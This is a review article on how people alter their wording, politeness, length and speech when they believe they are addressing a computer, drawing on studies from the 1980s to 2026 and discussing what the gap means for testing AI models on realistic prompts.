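# How People Change Their Language When They Address a Machine, and What It Means for Testing AI Models

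## What it means to address a machine

People often write and speak differently when they believe they are addressing a computer. Linguists and engineers have studied this change since the 1980s, first with database programs that accepted typed questions, later with robots and voice assistants, and now with chatbots built on large language models, which learn from text to produce replies. Developers test these models by sending them prompts. If the prompts are worded differently from what real users write, the test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

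*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study of how customers write to service staff and to chatbots, gives an example message that begins "Hi, I'm looking to plan a trip to Paris next month" and then asks for help with flights and a hotel. It also gives a terse version, "paris next month. flights hotels?", as typical of how people write to a chatbot. Zhang and Yu had a language model produce the terse version by lowering the grammar, politeness and vocabulary of the original, so it illustrates the contrast but is not evidence of it. Someone using a search box might type "paris flight hotel june". All three versions keep the destination, the date and both services, but the shorter two drop the greeting, the verbs and the words asking for help, which are most of the words that treat the reader as a person.

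Three questions about such a difference need separate answers: how large it is in real messages, what causes it, and whether it changes anything that a test of the model measures.

### Register and audience design

Linguists use the word "register" for a variety of language that goes with a kind of situation or addressee. The addressee is the listener or reader as the speaker imagines them, who may differ from the one actually there. Legal drafting is one register, and speech to infants, with its short sentences, repetitions and high pitch, is another. The boundaries between registers are gradual, and linguists disagree about where to draw them, but the term implies a set of features that recur together and that different speakers produce in the same situation, rather than a one-off adjustment.

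Allan Bell's 1984 theory of audience design, as *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) summarises it, is that people tailor their style to the audience they have in mind. An adult avoids complicated constructions with a child, and someone talking to a non-native speaker may slow down and drop idioms. The theory also covers auditors, people who are present and listening but not taking part. In one study that *More Than a Bot?* cites, the presence of an auditor, such as the mother, had a greater effect on how children spoke than the identity of the person they were talking to. A chatbot user who suspects that company staff read the conversations also has an auditor.

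Audience design can happen without any register. If one person shortens everything for the computer and another spells everything out, both are designing for their audience, but they don't share a variety of language.

Some researchers have doubted that a computer is an addressee. Bench-Capon and McEnery, in *People interact through computers not with them*, held that using a program is closer to reading a book or a notice than to having a conversation. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, allowed that a computer can be both a medium that people communicate through and a partner that they communicate with. Defining the addressee by what the speaker believes it is avoids having to decide what the computer really is. In this sense, machine-directed language is whatever people say or write to an addressee they believe is a computer, whether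 or not that language forms a register.

### The computer talk hypothesis

The idea that people use a distinct variety of language with computers goes back to Magdalena Zoeppritz, who worked at IBM's research centre in Heidelberg. In 1985 she reported that users of early rule-based systems produced odd formulations that seemed meant to suit a computer. She called this "computer talk", on the model of "baby talk" and "foreigner talk". According to Lotze's *Human-Machine Interaction as a Complex Socio-Linguistic Practice*, Krause and Hitzenberger described its features in 1992, after experiments with a German-language interface to school records. They observed simpler syntax, more overspecification (stating what the reader could have inferred), more formal, code-like notation, and fewer of the elements that frame a dialogue. Users also produced fewer polite phrases, fewer signals directed at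 the partner, and fewer of the small German particles that convey a speaker's attitude.

In one exchange from those experiments, a user asked how many pupils repeat "1 grade", and the system could not interpret the question. It answered the same question about "2 grades". The user then asked about "1 grades", which is as wrong in German as in English, and the system returned a number.

Calling computer talk a register means more than saying that people talk differently to computers. If it is a register, its features should turn up together, different users should share them, and they should persist when the task or the program changes. Two of the features on the 1992 list are slightly at odds, since overspecification lengthens a message and simplification usually shortens it.

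In *How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners*, Fischer (2006) tested the idea on recordings of people scheduling appointments with a computer (64 dialogues in German, 8 in English) and instructing robots. When the machine greeted users and asked how they were, some answered and asked back, while others ignored the question and gave an order. Fischer called the two groups players and non-players. How users responded to the opening predicted much of what followed, including over-careful articulation, pauses and reformulations in the appointment dialogues. In the robot dialogues, it predicted whether users gave commands or made statements, and whether they called the robot "he" or "it". Fischer concluded that such speech is not a homogeneous variety and should not be called a register, except perhaps as a set of much smaller ones. Robert Porzel, in a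 chapter of the volume that Fischer edited, disagreed and held that earlier studies had clearly shown that the register exists.

Fischer's work is good evidence that users don't all share a single set of features when they talk to a machine, but weaker evidence about why they differ. She inferred each user's idea of the machine from how they opened the conversation. Because that opening is itself language, her correlations show that certain ways of talking occur together in the same person, but only suggest that a preconception causes them. She did find some expectations in all her recordings, especially that the machine would have trouble with language. For example, after several failed proposals, one user began adding "nineteen-ninety-nine" to the date of an appointment.

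The register claim has returned in *Machine-Facing English* (Kim and Yi, 2025), which describes an emerging register with five traits: redundant clarity, directive syntax, controlled vocabulary, flattened prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech), and one intention per request. Kim and Yi base this description on qualitative observations from product-testing sessions with Korean-English bilinguals, and they call for empirical validation. Terse requests such as "paris next month. flights hotels?" are hard to fit into a register marked by redundant clarity.

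### The identification problem

If messages to chatbots turn out shorter than messages to staff, the writer's belief about the addressee is only one of the differences that could explain it. Lotze lists many more, among them the application, the input channel, the design of the dialogue, the architecture of the system, and the user's technical expertise and goals. In practice, several of these often change at once. People may take a routine question to the bot and a disputed bill to a person. They talk to a smart speaker and type to a website. The bot replies at once, and it misunderstands things that a person would not. People also bring habits from other systems. One participant in an experiment with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa asked aloud for "5 Tickets Gemäldegalerie Alte Meister", as if typing into a search engine.

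Statisticians call this an identification problem. Many ways of dividing the observed gap among these causes fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction, with language learners producing 18.0 words per turn with an AI partner and 12.1 with a human one. But the human dialogues averaged about 67 turns and the AI dialogues 22, because the human partners kept up a rapid back-and-forth while the AI took fewer, longer turns. Learners may well take longer turns when their partner does, whatever they believe the partner to be.

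Experiments can separate some of the causes. In *Reducing Variability in Natural-Language Interactions with Computers* (1984), half the subjects spoke to a program and half typed to the same program, which separates the effect of speaking or typing from the other causes. The standard way to study the effect of believing that one is addressing a machine is the Wizard of Oz study, in which participants think they are using a computer while a hidden person produces its replies. This lets the researcher decide what the "computer" can do. Fischer took this control furthest by giving her machines' replies in a fixed order regardless of what the user said, so differences between users could not come from differences in the machine's behaviour.

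However, everyone in Fischer's recordings thought they were dealing with a machine, so a hidden wizard alone does not isolate the effect of that belief. To measure that effect, a researcher also needs people who interact with the same partner but are told it is something else.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes a study of that kind with 27 computer science students. Each student had two text chats about Python code, one with a tutor labelled human and one with a tutor labelled AI, but the same human tutor wrote the feedback in both. Students reported writing more casually to the "human" and more explicitly to the "AI". The design fits the question, but the evidence is modest because the contrast comes from students' descriptions of their messages rather than the messages themselves.

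Gnewuch and colleagues measured the effect of a slightly different belief, that a human might take over the chat. In February 2019 they randomly assigned 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company to versions of one service chat. All the customers met "Lisa, an automated chatbot", and some also read an opening notice that a human colleague would take over if Lisa did not know the answer. Customers who saw no disclosure of human involvement averaged 7.12 words per message, compared with 8.75 for those who saw only the opening notice. Because assignment was random, differences in customers' problems or devices are unlikely to explain the gap. The notice also hinted that the bot had limits, but a follow-up experiment with 410 participants found no significant difference between the original wording and a neutral one.

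The notice led people to believe that a person might read along, which is weaker than believing they were writing to a person. In a separate check, viewers of recorded chats rated human involvement at 1.46 on a seven-point scale without the notice and 3.76 with it. If people fully believed they were writing to a person, their wording might well change more.

Zhang and Yu instead compared two sets of logs, and scored customers' messages to human agents 14.5% higher on politeness than messages to a chatbot. Nobody assigned the customers to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in their problems, their patience or the page they came from, and a statistical correction can only use what the logs record. Zhang and Yu suggest that users think of chatbots as less socially sensitive, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot test it. A developer who only wants training data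 that resembles chatbot traffic needs to account for the gap, whatever its cause. Knowing the cause would help to predict whether the gap will persist as chatbots improve, and to decide how to brief the people who write test prompts.

### When belief and fact come apart

Labels work only if people believe them, and people are poor at guessing for themselves whether a partner is human. In a communication game in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 84% of participants with a human partner thought the partner was human, as did 12% of those with an ordinary AI partner and 59% of those whose AI partner was instructed to seem humanlike. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents from online discussions with no AI believed that a participant was an AI. People judge by cues such as speed, repetition and a scripted manner, but *Socially fluent AI decouples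 conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) found these cues only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the partner was human or AI. Researchers who sort messages by their true recipient will therefore misclassify many whose writers believed they were addressing the other kind of partner.

In the telecommunications chat, employees stepped in for Lisa in 60.8% of conversations, and some customers saw no sign of it. A customer who types "wrong bill" is producing machine-directed language if she believes she is writing to a bot, even if an employee reads it. The players who mistook a humanlike AI for a person were therefore not producing machine-directed language, even though a model processed their words.

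Pasted text is harder to classify. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, contains many exact copies of jailbreaks, which are prompts shared online and meant to get round a model's restrictions. One of these appeared 3,903 times from 211 users. Whoever wrote it was addressing a machine, but the people who pasted it chose only to send it, not how it was worded, so the copies should not be treated as 3,903 independent samples of how people write to ChatGPT. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing such logs, shows a cluster of messages about generating prompts for the image program Midjourney, which are also likely to contain ready-made wording. Someone who pastes in a colleague's email for correction is sending text meant for a different reader.

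The concept of addressing a machine does not apply when one program writes an instruction for another, because no speaker holds a belief about the addressee. The style comes from the training and instructions of the program that wrote it. Such text is better treated as a separate category, but it still matters here because testers often use simulated users, language models that play the user's part in a test conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were consistently polite and mostly formal, while real people were mostly neutral in tone.

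### Test prompts, red-team inputs and real traffic

Deployment traffic consists of the messages that real users send to a released model. An evaluation prompt is an input that someone writes, generates or selects to test a model, and a red-team input is an evaluation prompt meant to provoke a harmful or undesired response. Because purpose separates these categories, the same jailbreak is deployment traffic when a user pastes it into ChatGPT and a red-team input when a tester does. Real messages can also become material for evaluation prompts, as when Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 of their conversations for a benchmark, a standard set of test items. When inputs differ systematically between testing and use, engineers call the difference distribution shift.

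People who write test items know that a machine will read them. But they also write for the colleagues who will review the items and for a grader who needs one defensible answer, and they don't need the answer themselves. So a test author and a user can both believe they are addressing a machine and still write differently.

To study how people use deployed chatbots, researchers rely heavily on WildChat. Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering free access to two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected and shared. Users didn't need an account. The public version holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, dated April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024. Conversations average about two and a half exchanges, and 53% of the exchanges are in English, followed by Chinese and Russian. In a sample of 1,000 conversations,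 a classifier labeled 61.9% of the opening English requests as writing assistance or creative writing and 6.7% as coding.

WildChat remains a standard source. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses it to study how people's prompting habits form. The paper prefers it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size from public demonstration sites, partly because WildChat records more about each conversation. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, drops those with tags such as adversarial or explicit, and samples 100,000 of the rest. This filtering is sensible for studying ordinary failures, but it also removes much of the material that red-team inputs ought to resemble.

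WildChat does not represent chatbot users in general. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the way WildChat was collected may attract sensitive or disallowed requests. An OpenAI content filter flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user messages, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Message length differs even more, though both datasets contain messages from real people. User messages average 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Message lengths in WildChat vary enormously, so a minority of very long messages, probably containing pasted documents, must account for much of its average.

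WildChat also has no comparison group writing to a human, so it can show how people's language varies when they address a machine, but not how believing they are addressing one changes it. Its users had also just agreed on screen to let researchers collect and share what they wrote, so each conversation had a human auditor of the kind Bell described.

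## Shorter, simpler and less polite written requests

WildChat has no messages written to a person, so it can't show on its own that people write differently to a machine. Studies with both kinds of messages go back to about 1980. Recent studies mostly find that people write shorter, plainer messages to the machine, but the average differences are much smaller than the two Paris requests suggest. In one recent experiment, people wrote longer messages to the machine.

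### Early typed dialogues

*Linguistic Analysis of Natural Language Communication with Computers* (Thompson, 1980) compared people talking face to face, typing to each other at terminals, and typing to a computer program. The experiments involved more than 80 subjects and produced over 80,000 words. Sentence length was very similar in all three settings. Sentence fragments also appeared in all three, so a terse fragment is not in itself a sign that someone is addressing a machine.

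Later studies reported a larger difference, though not the one people now expect. *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend* (Jönsson and Dahlbäck, 1988) reviews several of them. In one, Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner (1987) had 32 graduate students use a statistics package with help from a typed advice system that was really a hidden person. Of the students' messages, 24% were fragmentary and 31% contained at least one grammatical error, most often a missing word or phrase. Only 3% contained a pronoun, and half contained heavy noun phrases such as "a record of the listing of the names of the features".

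Guindon's group compared these figures with Thompson's and judged that the students had written more completely and formally than people typing to each other. Because the supposed computer rarely rejected or misunderstood anything, the group concluded that the students already believed a machine could not handle fragments when they arrived. But Jönsson and Dahlbäck point out that Guindon's group did not report how formal the adviser's own messages were, and the students may have been matching them. They also object that a count of grammatical errors depends on which grammar is used, and that linguists tend to apply the norms of written prose to dialogue.

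Another study in the same review shows how easily the effects of typing can be mistaken for the effects of addressing a machine. Reilly had 26 people fill in a form by typing questions to an expert, who looked up the answers in a database. The participants knew that the expert was a person, but 58% of their messages were ill-formed, mostly because of misspellings, fragments and omitted words. They also almost never typed the signals, such as "yes" or "go on", that keep a conversation moving. The 58% is not comparable with Guindon's 31%, because the two studies counted different things.

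Jönsson and Dahlbäck also collected 17 dialogues of their own, in Swedish, with a library catalogue, a course adviser and a hi-fi shop. Hidden people ran the language interface, and none of the participants said in interviews afterwards that they had suspected this. One participant asked about a study programme with "c-line courses?", then "prerequisites?", then "the structure of the courses?". Another used two full sentences to ask for better loudspeakers that would suit a small room and stay within a price limit.

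The 641 messages from both sides included only two indirect requests such as "Can you give me", a common way to make a request polite. Users still typed carefully. Few messages contained a mistake, and the raw recordings show many deletions made to correct one. No comparison group wrote to a person, so it is unclear from these dialogues whether indirect requests were rarer than usual.

Susan Brennan's *Conversation with and through computers* (1991) compared typed conversations with a simulated computer and with a human partner. People sent the computer significantly fewer acknowledgments, which are short replies confirming that a message was received and understood. They expected each turn to connect to the one before, whichever partner they had.

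A carefully controlled early experiment with speech found few differences. In *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction* (Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, 1993), twelve people asked a remote "travel agent" about flights. Six believed the agent was a computer and six believed it was a person, but the same experimenter answered both groups. The computer group simplified and controlled their language somewhat more and produced more utterances, but the groups did not differ significantly on most structural and conversational features. With six people in each group, only a large difference would have reached significance, so the result is weak evidence that the groups spoke alike.

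Both groups in the travel experiment became more concise over its three weekly sessions. If practice alone shortens requests, comparing experienced chatbot users with people who rarely contact a service desk would be misleading.

### Message length when researchers assign the addressee

Two later experiments randomly assigned people to conditions and were large enough to measure modest differences. In the first, the telecommunications chat, Gnewuch and colleagues tested one notice about human employees in the chatbot's greeting and another that appeared only when an employee stepped in. They also measured the share of function words, such as "the", "my" and "but", which hold a sentence together but carry little content.

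| What customers saw | Customers | Words per message | Function words | Employee replies per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither notice | 2,179 | 7.12 | 35.0% | 0.74 |
| Notice in the greeting | 2,326 | 8.75 | 39.9% | 1.03 |
| Notice when an employee stepped in | 2,110 | 7.21 | 35.7% | 1.02 |
| Both notices | 2,351 | 8.90 | 39.4% | 1.26 |

The greeting notice made messages 23% longer. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that about one of the 1.6 extra words was a function word, so much of the added length came from turning keywords into sentences. The later notice barely changed the average length, although it had a small effect in a statistical model that combined length, complexity and function words. The small effect is unsurprising because customers had already written at least one message before the notice could appear, and in more than a third of chats no employee stepped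 in.

The effect is small compared with the variation between customers. The greeting notice changed average message length by less than a third of a standard deviation, which was more than five words. In a model with no other control variables, the two notices together explained 2.5% of the variation in the combined measure of style.

The main result held in a second experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which every participant had the same problem, an unexpectedly high phone bill, and described it in their own words before contacting the service. This largely answers the objection that the notice changed what customers asked about as well as how they asked it, since someone who expects a human might bring up a more complicated problem.

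The other large experiment is closer to what people now do with chatbots. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to write simulated reports of unusual headaches or flu-like symptoms to either an AI chatbot or a doctor. Reports to the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about 11% shorter than the 255.6-character average for reports to the doctor, according to *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), a summary by the lead author's institution, the University of Würzburg.

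Twenty-seven characters is about five words, enough for "stiff neck since Monday", which a doctor assessing a headache would want to know. The researchers used a language model to score how useful each report was for judging urgency, with metrics that physicians had validated. Reports to the chatbot scored lower. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so it is probably not due only to the task of inventing an illness.

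The human reader was a doctor, who differs from a chatbot in having medical training and authority as well as in being human. People might write shorter reports to an untrained human too. A third group writing to a volunteer with no medical background would help separate these effects. Reis and colleagues measured the reports but not any advice based on them. They plausibly argue that missing details could lead even a good model to give wrong advice, but a chatbot can ask a follow-up question.

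### Politeness and grammar in customer service

In the telecommunications chats, customers who saw the greeting notice wrote longer messages, but an automated analysis found that their messages were slightly more negative. Gnewuch and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hill and others in which people used simpler vocabulary and more profanity with a chatbot than with a person.

Zhang and Yu, of Amazon, measured politeness most directly, by comparing messages to human agents with messages to a chatbot built on a large language model. They studied the point in a conversation where customers explain what they need. This is typically the first message, so customers have seen little of the other side's writing to imitate.

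Zhang and Yu had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, reason step by step and then rate each message from 1 to 5 on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher than messages to machines on politeness and formality, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Differences in informativeness, clarity of the request and strength of emotion were all under 1% and not statistically significant.

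Zhang and Yu published only relative differences, not the scores themselves, to protect data privacy. If messages to the chatbot averaged 3 for politeness, messages to human agents would have averaged about 3.4. In the Paris example, Zhang and Yu label the fuller request 3 on all three style scales and the terse one 1. The example therefore exaggerates the average gap several times over for politeness, and by much more for grammar and vocabulary.

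The small difference in vocabulary may be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed, is 0.038, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing six scales gives six chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The differences in politeness and grammar, both with p-values below 0.001, remain significant after the correction.

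The politeness scale is harder to interpret because it combined politeness with formality. "Thanks so much!!" is polite but informal, so a lower score could reflect fewer thanks, more slang or both. Zhang and Yu report no check of the ratings against human judges. A language model that rates whole messages may also score longer ones higher, since they have more room for a greeting and a "please".

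Zhang and Yu describe messages to the chatbot as shorter and more terse, but they give no word counts, and none of the six scales measures length. Their study therefore does not establish the claim, though the telecommunications experiment makes it believable.

Zhang and Yu did not assign customers at random, and the data are private, so other researchers cannot check whether the gap remains among customers with the same kind of problem. Some of it would probably remain, since a single sentence about human colleagues changed how customers wrote to Lisa, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

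Customers gave the chatbot about as much useful detail as they gave an agent, but people describing symptoms gave it less. This may be because a service request, such as "I want to cancel my contract", is often complete in a few words, whereas a description of a headache can always include more, and the writer has to decide when to stop. The scoring also differed. Reis and colleagues asked whether a report would support a medical judgement, while the service messages were rated on a general scale from 1 to 5, which could easily miss the loss of one symptom.

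### Whether terse messages are harder to interpret

Zhang and Yu were concerned that a model trained on messages to human agents would misread messages to a chatbot. They tested this on intent detection, which sorts a request into one of a fixed set of categories so that the service can route it. Their training data were about 13,000 opening messages to human agents, excluding greetings and other messages with no content.

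They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rewrite the original messages in a terse version and a formal version. The terse version was meant to score one point lower than the original on grammar, politeness and vocabulary, and the formal version one point higher, with the meaning unchanged. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, separately on the original messages, on each set of rewrites, and on all three sets combined. They tested it each time on the same 1,357 real messages to chatbots. All figures in the table are relative to the original messages, and the last column gives the change in the share of test messages classified correctly.

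| Training messages | Grammar | Politeness | Vocabulary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse rewrites | −15.8% | −18.7% | −12.8% | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites | +56.9% | +67.5% | +47.7% | −1.8% |
| All three sets combined | +35.3% | +44.5% | +31.1% | +2.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs training on a variety of styles, and that training on a single style harms performance even when that style resembles the messages the model will receive. The changes are small, however. Because the percentages are relative, even the 2.9% gain amounts to fewer than 40 of the 1,357 test messages. It is also the only one of the three changes that Zhang and Yu mark as statistically significant.

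The terse rewrites also resembled real chatbot messages less closely than intended. In Zhang and Yu's measurements, real messages to the chatbot scored about 13% lower than messages to human agents on politeness, 5% lower on grammar and 1.4% lower on vocabulary. The rewrites lowered all three scores too much, especially vocabulary, where the drop was about nine times too large. The model trained on them may have done worse because they exaggerated how people write to chatbots, rather than because they had only one style.

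The gain from the combined set may simply have come from its larger size. If each version contained about 13,000 messages, the combined set had about 39,000, and models often improve with more examples. To isolate the effect of style, Zhang and Yu would have needed a set of the same size without the variety in style, such as one made of paraphrases that kept the original tone.

It is also hard to know what mixture of styles in the combined set produced the gain. Three sets of equal size would average about 14% above the original on grammar and 16% on politeness, but the reported figures are 35.3% and 44.5%. About two thirds of the combined set would have to be formal rewrites to reach those averages. Either the sets differed in size or the scores have some other explanation.

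Zhang and Yu also tested every model on messages to chatbots and none on new messages to human agents, so their experiment can't show how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from one kind of message to the other. Even with that second test, part of any loss might come from chatbot users asking about different things rather than writing in a different style.

In another test, Zhang and Yu kept the model trained on the original messages and changed its input instead. If a chatbot message scored 2 or lower on any of the three style scales, they had it rewritten to match the style scores of a randomly chosen message to a human agent. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. They suggest that rewriting can blur the cues that reveal what a customer wants. That may well be right, but accuracy would also be expected to fall if the terse style had done little harm, because rewriting would then have little to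 fix and could only introduce errors.

In the telecommunications chats, the chatbot seems to have handled shorter messages better. Lisa answered only when it recognised the customer's intent with a confidence above 0.95, and otherwise passed the message to an employee. With the greeting notice, employee replies rose from 0.74 to 1.03 per chat. Customers who had read the notice were more likely to ask for a person, but only about 3% of all customers did so, which is probably too few to account for the whole rise. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the fuller messages, which were harder for the chatbot to match to an intent. Lisa was a 2019 system with prewritten answers, and a current language model would probably handle full sentences much better. Still, the result shows that terse messages are not always harder for a machine to handle.

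### Longer messages to a machine

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* found that people wrote longer messages to a machine than to another person in a communication game. The researchers randomly paired people with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5, and kept data from 109 participants. One player describes a figure from a grid of ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes, and the partner tries to pick it out. The partners swap roles each round, and each of ten figures comes up five times over 50 rounds.

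Pairs of people quickly settled on nicknames for the figures, such as "the ice skater". Their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to 6, while their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. When a person was paired with GPT-5, descriptions still averaged about 30 words in the last ten rounds, and the partner picked the right figure only about 70% of the time. The 30-word average includes GPT-5's descriptions, which were long and full of geometry, but the people in these pairs also wrote longer messages than people with a human partner.

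This contradicts the service chats less directly than it might seem. Nobody told the participants what their partner was, although 83% of those paired with GPT-5 identified it as an AI at the end. Many may have realised this only gradually, so they wrote an unknown share of their messages before they thought they were addressing a machine. They also had two practical reasons to write more that don't apply to a service customer's opening message. Their partner wrote at length, as the AI partner did with the language learners, and it often chose the wrong figure, which gave them good reason to add detail.

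In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' descriptions were then as short as those of human pairs, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate. This average again combines both partners, so it does not show how much the people shortened their own messages. The instructions also made participants much more likely to believe that GPT-5 was human, so the partner's style and participants' beliefs about it changed at the same time.

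## Slower and clearer speech to voice assistants

In experiments with scripted sentences, people tend to put more effort into saying them to a voice assistant than to a person, most often by taking longer to say them. People may also leave out words when they speak to an assistant, as they do in many typed requests, but these experiments can't show that because the wording is fixed.

### What changes in clear speech

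Researchers compare recordings on a few measures. Duration is the time a sentence or a vowel takes, and speaking rate is the number of syllables per second. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and researchers often give it in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. They measure loudness in decibels. Vowel spacing is how distinct a speaker keeps the vowels, judged by the resonant frequencies of the mouth and throat. In English, the vowels of "bead", "pot" and "boot" mark the corners of the range. In relaxed speech, vowels drift towards the middle, where listeners confuse them more easily.

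People slow down and articulate more carefully for someone who is hard of hearing. Phoneticians call this clear speech, or hyperarticulation when it is exaggerated. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) summarises a 1990 theory by the phonetician Björn Lindblom, in which speakers estimate how much a listener can work out without help from the sound itself. They put less effort into articulation when the listener can fill in a lot and more when they expect a misunderstanding.

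People can expect a voice assistant to understand them poorly even before it makes a mistake. Cohn, Segedin and Zellou (2022), in *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech*, played recorded voices to 23 students and asked how well each speaker would understand them. On a 100-point scale, they rated the voice of Siri, Apple's assistant, about 40 points lower than a human voice.

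### Alexa and a person with the same script

*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12 spoke to a research assistant and to an Amazon Echo, the smart speaker that runs Alexa. Both conversations took place over a video call and followed the same script. The addressee asked "What's number one?", and the participant read out a sentence such as "The word is pig". The addressee then reported what it had heard and asked the participant to repeat the sentence. In 4 of the 24 rounds, the addressee expressed uncertainty and offered two words, such as "pick" and "pig".

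The Echo played a recorded sequence with five-second gaps for the participant's replies and did not process any speech. The research assistant kept to the same timing. Real recognition errors therefore can't explain any difference between the two conversations.

Sentences to Alexa lasted about 10% longer and were about 0.16 semitones higher, which is about a sixth of the step between adjacent piano keys. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded estimates in the published statistical models. Adults stretched their sentences by about 13% and hardly changed their pitch. Children stretched theirs by about 8% and raised their pitch by about a quarter of a semitone.

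Participants also took about 5% longer to say a sentence when correcting an error than when confirming that they had been heard correctly. This was about half the difference in duration between talking to Alexa and talking to a person. After an error, children raised their pitch more for Alexa than for the research assistant.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the children's higher pitch to their experience of being misunderstood. They cite a study in which a voice assistant answered only half of young children's questions correctly. But they also cite a German experiment in which children aged 5 and 6 raised their pitch and loudness more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant, which is hard to explain in the same way.

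About half of the participants said Alexa seemed at least somewhat like a real person, but their answers did not predict how much they adjusted their speech overall. The research assistant ran the Alexa conversation from the same call, so participants knew a person could hear them. If that affected their speech, it probably made the two conversations more alike. The experiment could not measure loudness because the video software evened it out.

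### Features that did not differ

In German recordings of people talking to Alexa and to a human helper in the same room, people spoke more loudly to Alexa, possibly because they were further from it. *Prosodic differences in human- and Alexa-directed speech, but similar local intelligibility adjustments* (Cohn and Zellou, 2021) controlled for distance by giving 53 adults a head-mounted microphone and playing them recorded voices of Alexa and a human through headphones. The adults' loudness and vowels did not differ between the two.

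People spoke to Alexa more slowly than to the human partner, and at a higher and more varied pitch. The Alexa voice was lower and flatter than the human voice and no slower, so they were not imitating it. The differences in people's speech were only a few hundredths of a syllable per second and a few hundredths of a semitone. One likely reason they were so small is that both partners misheard half of the sentences, which gave people reason to speak carefully to both. After an error, participants spoke more loudly, more slowly and at a higher pitch to both partners alike. The human partner was only a recorded voice and a stock photograph, and may have seemed less like a person than a research assistant on a video call would.

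The Siri study used a similar design. Its first experiment had 30 participants and errors in 14% of rounds. People spoke about 3 decibels louder to Siri and used a narrower pitch range.

| Measure | Alexa on a video call (2024) | Recorded Alexa voice (2021) | Recorded Siri voice (2022, first experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration or rate | Longer sentences | Slower speech | No difference in vowel length |
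| Average pitch | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Variation in pitch | Not measured | Greater | Smaller |
| Loudness | Not measurable | No difference | Louder |
| Vowel spacing | Not measured | No difference | No overall difference |

These three studies come from the same laboratory and use nearly the same sentences, yet they found different sets of features. Pitch variation even changed in opposite directions. Older studies also conflict, with one reporting longer vowels in speech to a computer and another reporting shorter ones. Slowing down is the most common finding, but the results are weak support for a single register of speech to machines. *A model of rational interlocutors* treats wider vowel spacing as the clearest evidence of adjustment to a less able listener, but this wider spacing appeared only when people corrected certain errors by Siri.

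### Repeating after an error

Early speech recognisers made many mistakes, so engineers in the 1990s studied how people repeat themselves when a system mishears them. In *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998) simulated a system that failed at preset points and compared each sentence with its repetition. Repetitions contained 44% more pauses, and total pause time rose by 40%. The speech itself lasted 8.5% longer, loudness barely changed, and speakers stumbled less. When the system got only one part wrong, speakers stretched that part by 18% and more than doubled the pauses next to it.

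The errors did not depend on anything the participants said, but in interviews afterwards, 70% of them said that changing how they spoke had fixed the errors. People can apparently come to believe without evidence that clear speech works, and they could keep the habit after the machines that prompted it are gone.

Oviatt and colleagues argued that speaking more slowly and clearly could make recognition worse. Recognisers of the time matched sounds against patterns learned from ordinary, error-free speech, and exaggerated speech fitted those patterns less well. An error would make the user exaggerate, which would cause another error.

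*Specialized Acoustic Models for Hyperarticulated Speech* (Soltau and Waibel, 2000) measured how much accuracy a German speech recogniser lost when people repeated words after simulated confusions. It got 80.5% of words right in normal speech and 74.7% in the repetitions. Adding separate models for each speaking style raised these figures to 81.8% and 78.2%, so part of the loss came from a mismatch between the repeated speech and the training data.

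### Whether slowing down helps

Song, Rojas and Pycha (2025), in *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, tested a more recent system, Alexa. They had 21 people ask it to spell 120 short words, once at their everyday speed and once faster. In a sample of the recordings, the two speeds averaged 4.37 and 6.51 syllables per second. At the faster speed, Alexa's accuracy hardly changed for common words with few similar-sounding neighbours, but it fell from 77.5% to 59.8% for rare words with many such neighbours. Human listeners in an earlier study lost only about five percentage points on comparable words.

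Song and colleagues present this as a basis for understanding why people slow down for Alexa, but the support is only indirect because they did not test speech slower than normal. The fast speech was about 50% faster than the everyday speech, whereas Cohn's group measured a slowdown of about a tenth. The everyday sentences were also addressed to Alexa, so speakers may already have slowed down somewhat. People who hurry also usually articulate less carefully, so speaking rate alone may not explain the result.

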